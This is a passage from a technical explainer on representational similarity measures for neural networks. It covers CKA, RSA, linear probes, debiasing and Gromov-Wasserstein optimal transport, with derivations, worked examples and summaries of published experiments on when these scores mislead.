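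$$R^2 = \sum_{i:\,\lambda_i > 0} (u_i \cdot v)^2.$$

For CKA, write $K = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top$ and $L = vv^\top$ (the target's length cancels). The sum of products is then $v^\top K v = \sum_i \lambda_i (u_i \cdot v)^2$. The squared entries of $K$ add up to $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ and those of $L$ to 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i \cdot v)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

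Both formulas add up the same squared overlaps, but only CKA weights them by variance. Kornblith and colleagues give the general version for targets with many columns.

Suppose one feature accounts for 0.50 of a layer's variance, another for 0.05, and 45 further directions for 0.01 each. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.05^2 + 45 \times 0.01^2} = 0.507$.

| Target | $R^2$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|
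| The feature with share 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The feature with share 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One of the 45 small directions | 1 | 0.02 |
| An equal mix of the two features | 1 | 0.54 |

Removing the largest feature from the layer would raise the second feature's CKA from 0.10 to 0.60 without changing that feature. The exclusive-or layer has the same problem, because about 98% of the target lies along a direction that accounts for only 7% of the layer's variance.

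No $\lambda_i$ can exceed $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$, so for a scalar target CKA is never higher than the in-sample $R^2$. A high CKA therefore guarantees that a linear probe can fit the target on those inputs, but a probe may still fit it when CKA is low. The bound doesn't extend to targets with several columns. For the circle of frequency 5 and a one-hot target, CKA is 0.19 and $R^2$ is 0.034.

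A penalty on the probe's weights brings the two scores together. Ridge regression with penalty $\alpha$ multiplies the prediction along each direction by $\lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \alpha)$, so the overlap between prediction and target becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}\,(u_i \cdot v)^2.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this score is $R^2$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the features with shares 0.50, 0.05 and 0.01 score 0.91, 0.50 and 0.17. For very large $\alpha$, the scores are proportional to the shares, as in CKA. So, apart from normalisation, CKA with a scalar target measures what a probe with a very large penalty would recover.

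### CKA between two networks as average agreement of readouts

CKA between two layers also has an interpretation in terms of probes, although no target appears in its formula. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that it is the normalised average agreement between the layers' best linear readouts over random targets. Call the layers $A$ and $B$, with centred activations $H_A$ and $H_B$ on the same $n$ inputs, and let $z$ be a target with one number per input. The proof goes as follows:

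1. For each layer, choose the readout weights $w$ that maximise $\frac1n z^\top H w - \frac b2 \|w\|^2$. This rewards agreement with the target and charges for large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = \frac{1}{nb} H^\top z$.
2. The readout is then $Hw = Kz$, where $K = \frac{1}{nb} HH^\top$.
3. Measure the agreement between the two readouts by their inner product, $(K_A z)\cdot(K_B z) = z^\top K_A K_B z$.
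4. Average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. All cross terms vanish, which leaves $\mathrm{tr}(K_A K_B)$, the sum of products of matching entries.
5. Divide by the square root of the product of each layer's average agreement with itself. The constants $n$ and $b$ cancel, and the result is the CKA of $A$ and $B$.

The theorem gives a meaning to a high score between two layers, but the average is over targets that assign an unrelated random number to each input. Almost all of these targets are noise that there is no reason for a network to compute, and a function such as $c_1$ has no special weight among them. Two layers can have a high CKA even if only one holds $c_1$, provided that $c_1$ accounts for little of the variance. Harvey and colleagues outline an extension to targets that vary smoothly with the input, which would make the average more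 relevant to real tasks.

### Comparing two layers on one fixed target

With a hypothesised function, we can stop at the third step, before the averaging. Harvey and colleagues mention the resulting score, $z^\top K_A K_B z$, as a possible tool for hypothesis-driven comparisons but don't test it. It lies between a probe and a similarity measure because it compares two layers only in how they represent one chosen target. If the target has several columns, as a circle does, we add up the columns' scores.

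They also allow other penalties. In general,

$$K = \tfrac1n\, H\,G^{-1} H^\top, \qquad G = a\,\tfrac1n H^\top H + b I,$$

where $a$ charges for large outputs and $b$ for large weights. With $a = 0$, averaging over targets leads to CKA. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the readouts are ordinary least-squares predictions (if $H^\top H$ is invertible), and averaging leads to CCA. With $a = 1$ and $b > 0$, they are ridge predictions.

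The least-squares version of the fixed-target score can distinguish two layers that hold the same half of a function from two that hold complementary halves, which the $R^2$ values of two separate probes cannot do. Let the target $z$ have length 1 and be the sum of two uncorrelated parts of equal size. If layer $A$ holds only the first part and layer $B$ only the second, each probe has an $R^2$ of 0.5, but the score is 0 because the predictions are uncorrelated. If both layers hold only the first part, each probe again has an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the score is also 0.5. If one layer predicts the target perfectly, the score equals the $R^2$ of the other, so an ordinary probe is enough.

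If we replace layer $B$ with the target, the score is proportional to $z^\top K_A z$, which is the probe's $R^2$ for the least-squares version and the numerator of CKA for the version with $a = 0$.

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) define a related measure of the same name (short for "uniform linear probing") as the largest root-mean-square gap between the ridge predictions from two layers, over all targets up to a fixed size. The squared distance they compute is, up to scaling, the sum of the squared entries of $K_A - K_B$. This is an upper bound on the square of the largest gap and, as Harvey and colleagues show, also the average squared gap over random targets. If the GULP distance between two layers is small, their ridge probes for $c_1$ must therefore make similar predictions, though those predictions may be poor. The distance can also be large because of other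 targets, even if the two probes for $c_1$ agree.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared similarity measures on 37 image classifiers. They gave random labels to 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression from each network's representation to those labels, and measured how much each pair of networks differed in their predictions on new images. For each ridge penalty they tried, the GULP distance with the same penalty matched the ranking of these differences best, ahead of CKA and CCA. A researcher who plans to use ridge probes can therefore choose a similarity measure that matches them.

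### Bias with few inputs

CKA between unrelated representations is not zero. Suppose one shuffles the rows of the target, so that each input gets the target value of another. Averaged over all shuffles, the centred matrix $L$ becomes $\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}$ times the centring matrix, and the average score is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{R_K R_L}}{n-1}, \qquad R_K = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

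with $R_L$ defined in the same way from the eigenvalues of $L$. The quantity $R_K$ is the participation ratio, an effective number of directions. It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one dominates.

For two unrelated layers of 128 independent, equally variable units, this chance level is about 0.50 on 128 inputs and 0.035 on 3,481. Replacing one layer with a single-number target, which has $R_L = 1$, lowers the chance level on 128 inputs to about 0.06. The bias is therefore much larger when comparing two wide layers than when comparing a layer with a simple target. On the four exclusive-or inputs, the chance level is 0.36, well above the layer's score of 0.098. RSA with a Pearson or Spearman correlation has a chance level of exactly zero, because it leaves out the diagonal of the matrices.

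That diagonal is where the bias comes from. As Xiong and colleagues explain, the usual formula includes each input's similarity to itself, which is large in any representation. *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007) derived a correction for the numerator of CKA, a quantity known as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Set the diagonals of both similarity matrices to zero, call the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and compute

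$$h(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf 1}{n-2}\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Debiased CKA, as *MIRCID* (2026) writes it out, is

$$\frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}}.$$

The debiased CKA estimate can be negative. It also still has some bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They instead study the corresponding distance, which has an unbiased estimator but depends on the overall scale of the activations.

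The correction works well with enough inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units on 25,000 inputs, and debiased CKA was at most 0.00054 after shuffling. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses the debiased score because the ordinary one can be high even for random representations when features outnumber samples. With very few inputs, the correction is erratic, and it gives −1 for the exclusive-or layer.

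The correction is also unnecessary there, since it treats the inputs as a sample from a larger population, and those four are the whole population. It is likewise unnecessary for the modular sums if one uses all 3,481 pairs, because the ordinary CKA is then the exact value for that set of inputs. The units can also be a sample, as in a brain recording, which covers only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives corrections for both kinds of sampling. In an artificial network one can normally record every unit, so only the sampling of inputs matters.

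A more general remedy is to compare any score with the scores obtained after shuffling the rows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle 200 times, take roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero, and rescale so that a perfect match remains 1. If the original score came from a search for the best layer, each shuffle has to repeat that search, as with probes, using the same shuffled order for every layer. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, compared on 1,024 captioned images. Earlier work had found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models. With the correction, the correlation between capability and linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so much of the apparent trend came from the size of the networks.

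## When similarity scores mislead about what is computed

RSA and CKA give the most weight to whatever varies most in a layer. Experiments show that the functions a network computes often account for unequal amounts of variance, so a layer can score low even though it computes the hypothesised function, or score high without computing it.

### Perfect accuracy with little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two functions of 32 binary digits. The easy function is the value of one digit, and the hard function is the sum modulo 2 (XOR) of four others. The remaining 27 digits are irrelevant. Each function has its own output, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the two play the same role in the network. The networks learned both perfectly,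 including on held-out inputs.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, measured how strongly the last hidden layer represents each function. Like Kutluozen and colleagues, they used a backward regression, and they recorded how much of the activations' variance each function's value explained. The two functions are statistically independent, so their shares of the variance don't overlap. The easy function explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

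The network still uses the hard function. For each function, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted for its two values and added multiples of this difference to the layer's activations. This flipped the network's answer for that function on every test input. It didn't change the answer for the other function, except when they moved the activations extremely far along the hard function's direction.

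A linear probe would recover both functions from this layer, because the output units are linear readouts. Methods that favour high variance detect only the easy one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs form two clean clusters according to the easy function, and the hard function makes no visible difference. The network still computes the easy function perfectly when only those two components are kept, but its accuracy on the hard one stays at chance with fewer than four. The worked example in the previous section, which used the same shares (0.50 and 0.05), gave CKA scores of 0.99 and 0.10.

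### Why the easy function dominates

One cause is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy function almost at once, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were improving on the hard one. To reverse the order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard function alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy function still dominated.

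The other cause is that a network can build a nonlinear function in several ways. It can compute exclusive or as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Some of the layer's variance may then come from these components, which a regression on the function's final value doesn't fully count. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also predicted the activations from a one-hot code for every combination of the four relevant digits. Any function of those digits is linear in this code. In networks trained on both functions at once, a large gap between the functions remained. In networks that had learned the hard function first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard function scored slightly higher.

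A function that equals 1 for 10% of inputs also explained less variance than an equally difficult one that equals 1 for 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic. If the activations for the two values are equally far apart in both cases, the variance explained is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs for which the function equals 1. This is 0.09 for the rare function and 0.25 for the common one. In transformers, functions took up more variance if they were reported earlier in the output sequence or had more possible values.

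These tendencies have exceptions, so allowing for difficulty isn't enough to correct a score. In residual networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, shape accounted for the most variance, although colour was the easiest to learn. The simple networks were slightly biased toward the hard function when trained with the common optimiser Adam and moderate dropout.

### Layers that compute the same function can look different

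Two ways of building exclusive or are enough to mislead a similarity measure. In a constructed example, layer A holds "either input" and "both inputs", while layer B holds "only the first" and "only the second". A linear readout can compute exclusive or from A by subtracting "both inputs" from "either input", and from B by adding its two values. Layer C copies the inputs, so no linear readout can compute exclusive or from it.

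| Input | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

After centring, and multiplying by four to avoid fractions, the squared entries of $B^\top A$ add up to 64, and those of $A^\top A$ and $B^\top B$ to 320 each. The CKA of A and B is therefore $64/320 = 0.20$. The other scores follow in the same way, and RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation gives the same order:

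| Layers compared | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | −0.79 |
| A and C | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| B and C | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Layers A and B both compute XOR, but by both measures they are less similar to each other than either is to the layer that doesn't. Layer A maps 01 and 10 to the same point and keeps 00 and 11 apart, while layer B maps 00 and 11 to the same point and keeps 01 and 10 apart.

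Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. They trained five networks on each set of tasks and compared the networks by RSA:

- Networks trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained on the easy task alone, and very different from networks trained on the hard task alone.
- Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to one another.
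- Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like other networks trained on exactly the same tasks than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

The scores above used Euclidean distance, but cosine distance gave a similar pattern. This pattern also affects the common practice in neuroscience of treating the similarity between two brains as the highest score a model could reach. By that standard, networks that were trained on easy tasks and cannot do the hard ones would match the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks match each other.

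Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation. A system can therefore compute a function step by step without a simple probe or a similarity measure detecting it. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows what is possible rather than what trained networks are likely to do.

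### High scores without the function

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, looked for the opposite error. They took electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys and created a table of random numbers the same size as each recording. They then adjusted the numbers step by step to make them more similar to the recording, until the similarity score was close to 1. As they did so, they tested whether a linear classifier could decode the experiment's task variable from the numbers. In two of the experiments, for example, the variable was whether the monkeys had to attend to the colour or the motion of dots on a screen.

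They did this with several measures, including CKA, linear regression and angular Procrustes similarity, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and converts the remaining mismatch into a score from 0 to 1. They then asked what score the artificial data needed before the classifier recovered 90% of the task information in the recording. In one of the two attention experiments, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also depended on the recording, with angular Procrustes requiring 0.5 in that experiment and 0.8 in the other. In the other experiment, data optimised for CKA or unregularised regression never matched the recording's decoding accuracy, even with scores close to 1. Some forms of cross-validated ridge regression had the same problem.

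The explanation is again variance. Suppose we replace one principal component of a layer with random noise of the same variance and compare the result with the original layer. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along each component and $k$ for the one replaced. With enough inputs, the noise is almost uncorrelated with everything else, so only the other components contribute to the overlap:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

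NBS is normalised Bures similarity, a relative of CKA that adds up singular values instead of their squares. The angular Procrustes score is $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$. Cloos and colleagues confirmed these formulas on all five recordings. For the layer from the previous section, with variance shares of 0.50, 0.05 and 45 times 0.01, they give:

| Replaced by noise | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
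|---|---|---|---|
| The feature with share 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Everything except the feature with share 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The feature with share 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In each of the last two rows, half the variance is destroyed, but CKA is 0.97 in one and 0.03 in the other. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.97 while sharing only one feature.

The experiment shows that a high score isn't sufficient evidence that two systems represent the same task variables. It doesn't show how often real networks get misleadingly high scores, because the artificial data wasn't trained to perform any task. Cloos and colleagues also note that the results partly reflect how their optimisation method behaves.

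A high score also doesn't show how a layer divides the work among its neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra training term that pushed hidden neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The specialised networks had a CKA of 0.976 with ordinary networks, the same as ordinary networks had with one another, and RSA and Procrustes scores didn't differ significantly either. Yet the specialised networks did slightly worse on heavily blurred images (28.2% correct against 31.8%), and their connections were more segregated by digit. This limitation matters less when testing whether a layer computes a given function, because a linear readout doesn't depend on whether single neurons specialise. Bertram and colleagues say their results limit what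 the measures can support but don't invalidate them.

### Probes and RSA on the same layers

How often do the two methods disagree in practice? Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared them on phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. This is an older result, on models much smaller than current speech systems, but the design is unusually thorough. They studied three networks:

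- a transformer trained to transcribe speech,
- a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with images,
- a recurrent network trained to transcribe the same captions.

They analysed the layers of each network at two scales, with trained weights and with random weights, leaving out two very large layers in the transformer. At the local scale, a linear probe predicted the phoneme at one moment from the activations at that moment, and RSA tested whether moments with the same phoneme had similar activations. At the global scale, they pooled the activations over a whole utterance. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, and RSA tested whether utterances with similar phoneme transcriptions had similar pooled activations.

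RSA and the probe agreed only at the global scale, where both clearly separated trained from random networks, in the recurrent networks from the first recurrent layer onwards. At the local scale, RSA gave low correlations throughout and barely distinguished trained networks from random ones. The local probe scored well, and on the transformer it showed a clear effect of training. On the recurrent networks, however, it did nearly as well with random weights, so a researcher who used only this probe would have concluded that training hardly affected how these networks represent phonemes.

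Both local results have plausible explanations. A random recurrent layer mixes each moment with the ones before it, and this context can help a linear probe. The RSA scores were low partly because few pairs of moments share a phoneme. If a fraction $p$ of pairs have the same target value, the Pearson correlation between similarity and sameness is

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{same}} - \mu_{\text{different}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

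where the $\mu$s are the average similarities of the two kinds of pairs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all pairs. For $c_1$ in the modular sums, $p$ is 1/60 and the square root is 0.128. Even if pairs with the same $c_1$ were two standard deviations more similar than the rest, RSA would report only 0.26. A low RSA score against a one-hot target is therefore weak evidence of absence.

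The global agreement is harder to interpret because the two methods tested slightly different things. The probe predicted which phonemes were present, while the RSA target also depended on their order. RSA could also have picked up image similarity, since captions that sound alike may describe similar images. Chrupała and colleagues checked this for the image-matching network by predicting phoneme similarity from image similarity, then measuring how much the error fell when they added activation similarity. The error still fell substantially in the top layers.

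### How researchers test similarity measures

Deciding which similarity measure to trust requires cases where the right answer is known. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can do, and specific, meaning that it shouldn't react to changes that have no such effect.

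One test of specificity compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. PWCCA, a weighted version of canonical correlation analysis, rated the seventh layers of the two models as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better. A test of sensitivity deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the measured distance exceeded the usual distance between two differently initialised models. CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance reached its threshold at about 85%, with probe accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

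Ding and colleagues then turned this into a general test:

1. Collect many representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or starting weights.
2. Take the one with the best performance on some task as a reference.
3. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in performance.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

Some of their results for language models, as Spearman correlations, were:

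| What varies | Performance measured by | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on deceptive inference problems | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical problems | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

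Procrustes was never far behind the best measure in the first three rows. In the last row, all three measures were nearly useless.

A measure can also react strongly to changes that hardly matter. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider what happens when some of the inputs' activations all move a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, almost all the variance in the changed layer comes from whether an input has moved. Its CKA with the original layer therefore approaches the CKA between the original layer and a yes-or-no target, "has this input moved?". If $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay in place, $\bar x_S$ is their mean activation vector in the centred original layer, and $R$ is the participation ratio, the limit is

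$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{R}.$$

The formula also covers moving a single input, because moving one point has the same effect, after centring, as moving all the others the opposite way. Moving one of the 3,481 modular sums very far from the rest would lower CKA from 1 to 0.0009, for a layer with $R = 10$ and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the mean. Davari and colleagues also moved a whole class of image representations away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. In that case, however, CKA soon dropped to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy.

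Davari and colleagues then retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate. The version with CKA raised between all layers was 85.5% accurate, and the version with it lowered was 85.4% accurate. They also made the table of scores between layers resemble pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree, with accuracy still above 85%. In the version with high scores, the training had moved part of one class far away from the rest, much as in their theorem. They advise more caution with networks whose training history is unknown, but don't conclude that CKA is useless, since many applications may never involve such changes.

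*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), the broadest benchmark so far, applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures for graphs, language and images. Two tests check whether similarity tracks differences in the networks' accuracy or individual outputs. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of networks trained differently, for example with different proportions of random labels. The last checks whether a measure scores nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

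The most relevant test here is whether a measure can distinguish networks that rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data that revealed the correct label more reliably for some groups of networks than for others. CKA separated the groups perfectly on the image classifier ResNet-18, with a score of 1.00. On BERT, it scored 0.38, and even the best measures scored only 0.64.

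In 2026, Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reported the best results yet on ReSi's accuracy and output tests for language and images. Some of their new measures turn a layer's similarity matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, then compare the walks after $t$ steps. For CKA, one can work out what this does. The transition matrix is $P = \frac1N \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha K$, where $K$ is the centred similarity matrix of $N$ inputs and $\alpha$ is a constant. Since the rows and columns of $K$ add up to zero, the cross terms vanish and

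$$P^t = \tfrac1N \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha^t K^t.$$

Centring removes the first term and normalisation removes $\alpha^t$. With a linear kernel, the result is ordinary CKA with every variance $\lambda_i$ raised to the power $t$, which favours large features even more. With $t = 2$, the feature with share 0.05 would score 0.01 instead of 0.10. A measure that better predicts how networks behave overall can therefore be worse at finding a particular function in a layer.

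### Validating similarity with probes is circular

Judging similarity measures by how well they agree with probe accuracy can't reveal cases in which the probe was wrong, for example because it did part of the computation itself. It can also penalise a correct measure. Probes score equally on two layers that hold complementary halves of a function, so a measure that correctly reported a large distance between them would be counted as wrong.

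The circularity matters most when there is a hypothesised function to probe for. If we trust a similarity measure because it agrees with probes, we could use the probe instead. Ding and colleagues discuss the related idea of defining the distance between two representations as the difference in their probe accuracies. They object that a small set of probes may not capture all the differences, which is a reason to want measures that don't depend on a list of targets.

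Similarity scores can instead be checked against the network's own behaviour, as in the last two rows of Ding and colleagues' table and in two of the ReSi tests, but the correlations are then much weaker. The other ReSi tests build the differences into the networks. Neither approach fully determines what happens inside. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently, and their training tests compare only the last hidden layers. None of the six tests compares a layer with the values of a hypothesised function, so even a high rank in ReSi is little evidence that a measure works for that comparison. Model L provides a more direct test, because its training fixes places where $c_1$ and $c_2$ must be readable.

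### Does variance matter after all?

A good argument for weighting similarity measures by variance is that a function that accounts for more variance is harder to disturb. If a function has two equally common values and accounts for a share $p$ of the layer's total variance $V$, the average activations for the two values are $2\sqrt{pV}$ apart. If the easy function's share is 0.50 and the hard function's is 0.05, this distance is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large for the easy function. Random noise would therefore obscure the hard function's values first. In line with this, Lampinen and colleagues needed much smaller changes to flip the network's answers for the hard function than for the easy one.

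Variance also affects which functions later training learns to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the layer, with labels that the two functions predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So if the question is which functions a newly trained readout would use, a variance-weighted score may be more informative than a probe trained for one function at a time.

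A similarity measure that ignored variance would mislead too, because many low-variance directions are noise. The network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its last hidden layer, so a measure that weighted all directions equally would mostly compare directions the network doesn't use. Lampinen and colleagues also accept that high-variance functions matter to the network, and that a network trained on both tasks looks similar to one trained on only the easy task because the two share a computation.

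But this argument only supports a claim about robustness and ease of learning, so it doesn't justify treating a low score as evidence that a layer doesn't compute a function. The network's output weights, which were trained together with the layer, recover the hard function without error from 5% of the variance.

### Removing other functions before comparing

If something else in the layer dominates the score, one can sometimes remove it first. Chrupała and colleagues' check for image similarity works on this principle, and the same idea suits the modular sums. The following is a proposal, not a published result:

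1. Predict the layer's activations from one-hot codes for $a$ and $b$ by least squares, using all 3,481 inputs.
2. Subtract the predictions.
3. Compute CKA or RSA between what remains and the coded values of $c_1$.

This removes everything that depends on $a$ alone or $b$ alone, and any sum of the two. It keeps whatever depends only on $c_1$, because each value of $c_1$ occurs exactly once with each value of $a$ and exactly once with each value of $b$. In the earlier example of a layer that holds $c_1$ on one circle and $b$ on another three times as wide, CKA with the correct circle for $c_1$ would rise from 0.11 to 1.

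The method requires knowing what else the layer represents, which is easy when the input is two numbers and much harder when it is a sentence. If the other functions are correlated with the target, subtracting them also removes part of the target. The method also doesn't correct for how the target is coded, so with a one-hot target the score in this example would still be only 0.19.

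## Comparing by optimal transport

Unlike RSA and CKA, optimal transport searches for the best match between two sets of points. Gao and colleagues use the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance mainly to compare layers with one another, but they first check it against the known sums in Model L.

### A three-point example

One set of points lies at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another lies at 2, 4 and 5. Each point carries a third of its set's weight. Optimal transport moves the first set's weight onto the second in the way that minimises the total of weight moved times squared distance. Of the six ways to pair the points, keeping them in order (0 with 2, 1 with 4, 3 with 5) gives the smallest total, $(4 + 9 + 4)/3 = 5.67$. Pairing them in reverse order gives the largest, $(25 + 9 + 1)/3 = 11.67$. The square root of the smallest total, 2.38, is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets.

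The coupling $\pi$ is a table whose entry $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight moved from point $i$ of the first set to point $j$ of the second. Here it has three entries of 1/3 and six zeros. A coupling can also split a point's weight. If the second set had only the points 2 and 5, each would need half the total weight, and the point at 1 would send 1/6 to each. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move earth with the least effort, and to Kantorovich, who allowed splitting in 1942.

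Ordinary optimal transport needs a distance from each point in one set to each point in the other. There is no such distance between a layer and a target, because a row of the layer may have 128 numbers while $c_1$ is one integer or a list of 59. Even when two layers have the same width, the first activation in one may be unrelated to the first in the other. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, point out that ordinary transport is also sensitive to rotations, so rotating a layer's activations would change the result even if the layer still held the same information.

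### The GW objective

GW uses only the distances within each set. In the example, the first set has gaps of 1 and 2, and the second has gaps of 2 and 1, so the sets are mirror images. Pairing the points in reverse order makes all the internal distances match, so the GW distance is 0, even though this pairing is the worst one for ordinary transport.

For two representations of $n$ inputs, the definition used by Gao and colleagues is

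$$\rho = \min_{\pi}\; \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(D_1(i,k) - D_2(j,l)\big)^2\, \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

- $D_1(i,k)$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $k$ in the first representation.
- $D_2(j,l)$ is the distance between inputs $j$ and $l$ in the second, which can be the coded target.
- $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight that matches input $i$ in the first representation with input $j$ in the second. All entries are at least 0, and each row and each column adds up to $1/n$.

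Each term asks what happens if $i$ is matched with $j$ and $k$ with $l$, and charges for the difference between the two distances. For the three points, pairing in order gives $2(1 + 1 + 0)/9 = 0.44$, because every pair of points counts twice. (Some definitions take the square root or include a factor of ½.)

Houry and colleagues explain that $\rho$ is 0 exactly when some map carries one set of points, with their weights, onto the other and preserves all distances. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a layer's points therefore doesn't change $\rho$.

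### Computing the distance

Gao and colleagues use a conditional-gradient solver from the Python Optimal Transport library. Such a solver works roughly as follows:

1. Compute the two $n \times n$ distance matrices.
2. Start from some coupling, usually the even one with $\pi_{ij} = 1/n^2$.
3. For every $i$ and $j$, compute how badly matching them would fit the current coupling, $C_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} (D_1(i,k) - D_2(j,l))^2\, \pi_{kl}$.
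4. Solve an ordinary transport problem with $C$ as the table of costs.
5. Move from the current coupling towards this solution as far as the objective keeps falling, then return to step 3. Stop when it no longer falls.

Computed directly, step 3 takes $n^4$ operations. Expanding the square reduces this to about $n^3$, because only the term $-2 D_1 \pi D_2$ depends on the coupling, and matrix multiplication can compute it. One comparison using all the inputs took Gao and colleagues 2 minutes, so they drew 1,000 inputs at random, which cut the time to 5 seconds. At that rate, comparing 93 representations with three targets takes 23 minutes instead of more than nine hours. Newer solvers make subsampling less necessary. On a laptop, Houry and colleagues' fastest solver matched two three-dimensional shapes of about 4,000 points each in 2 seconds, while an older method took 81.

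Finding the best coupling is NP-hard in general, so no known method is both fast and guaranteed to find it. The solver can stop at a local optimum, a coupling that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. Houry and colleagues matched two poses of a human body from 500 random starts and found 25 local optima, which corresponded to swapped body parts. Seyedi and colleagues recommend several starting points for this reason. Stopping at a worse coupling makes the computed distance too large, never too small, so a small value is more trustworthy than a large one, which may only mean that the search failed.

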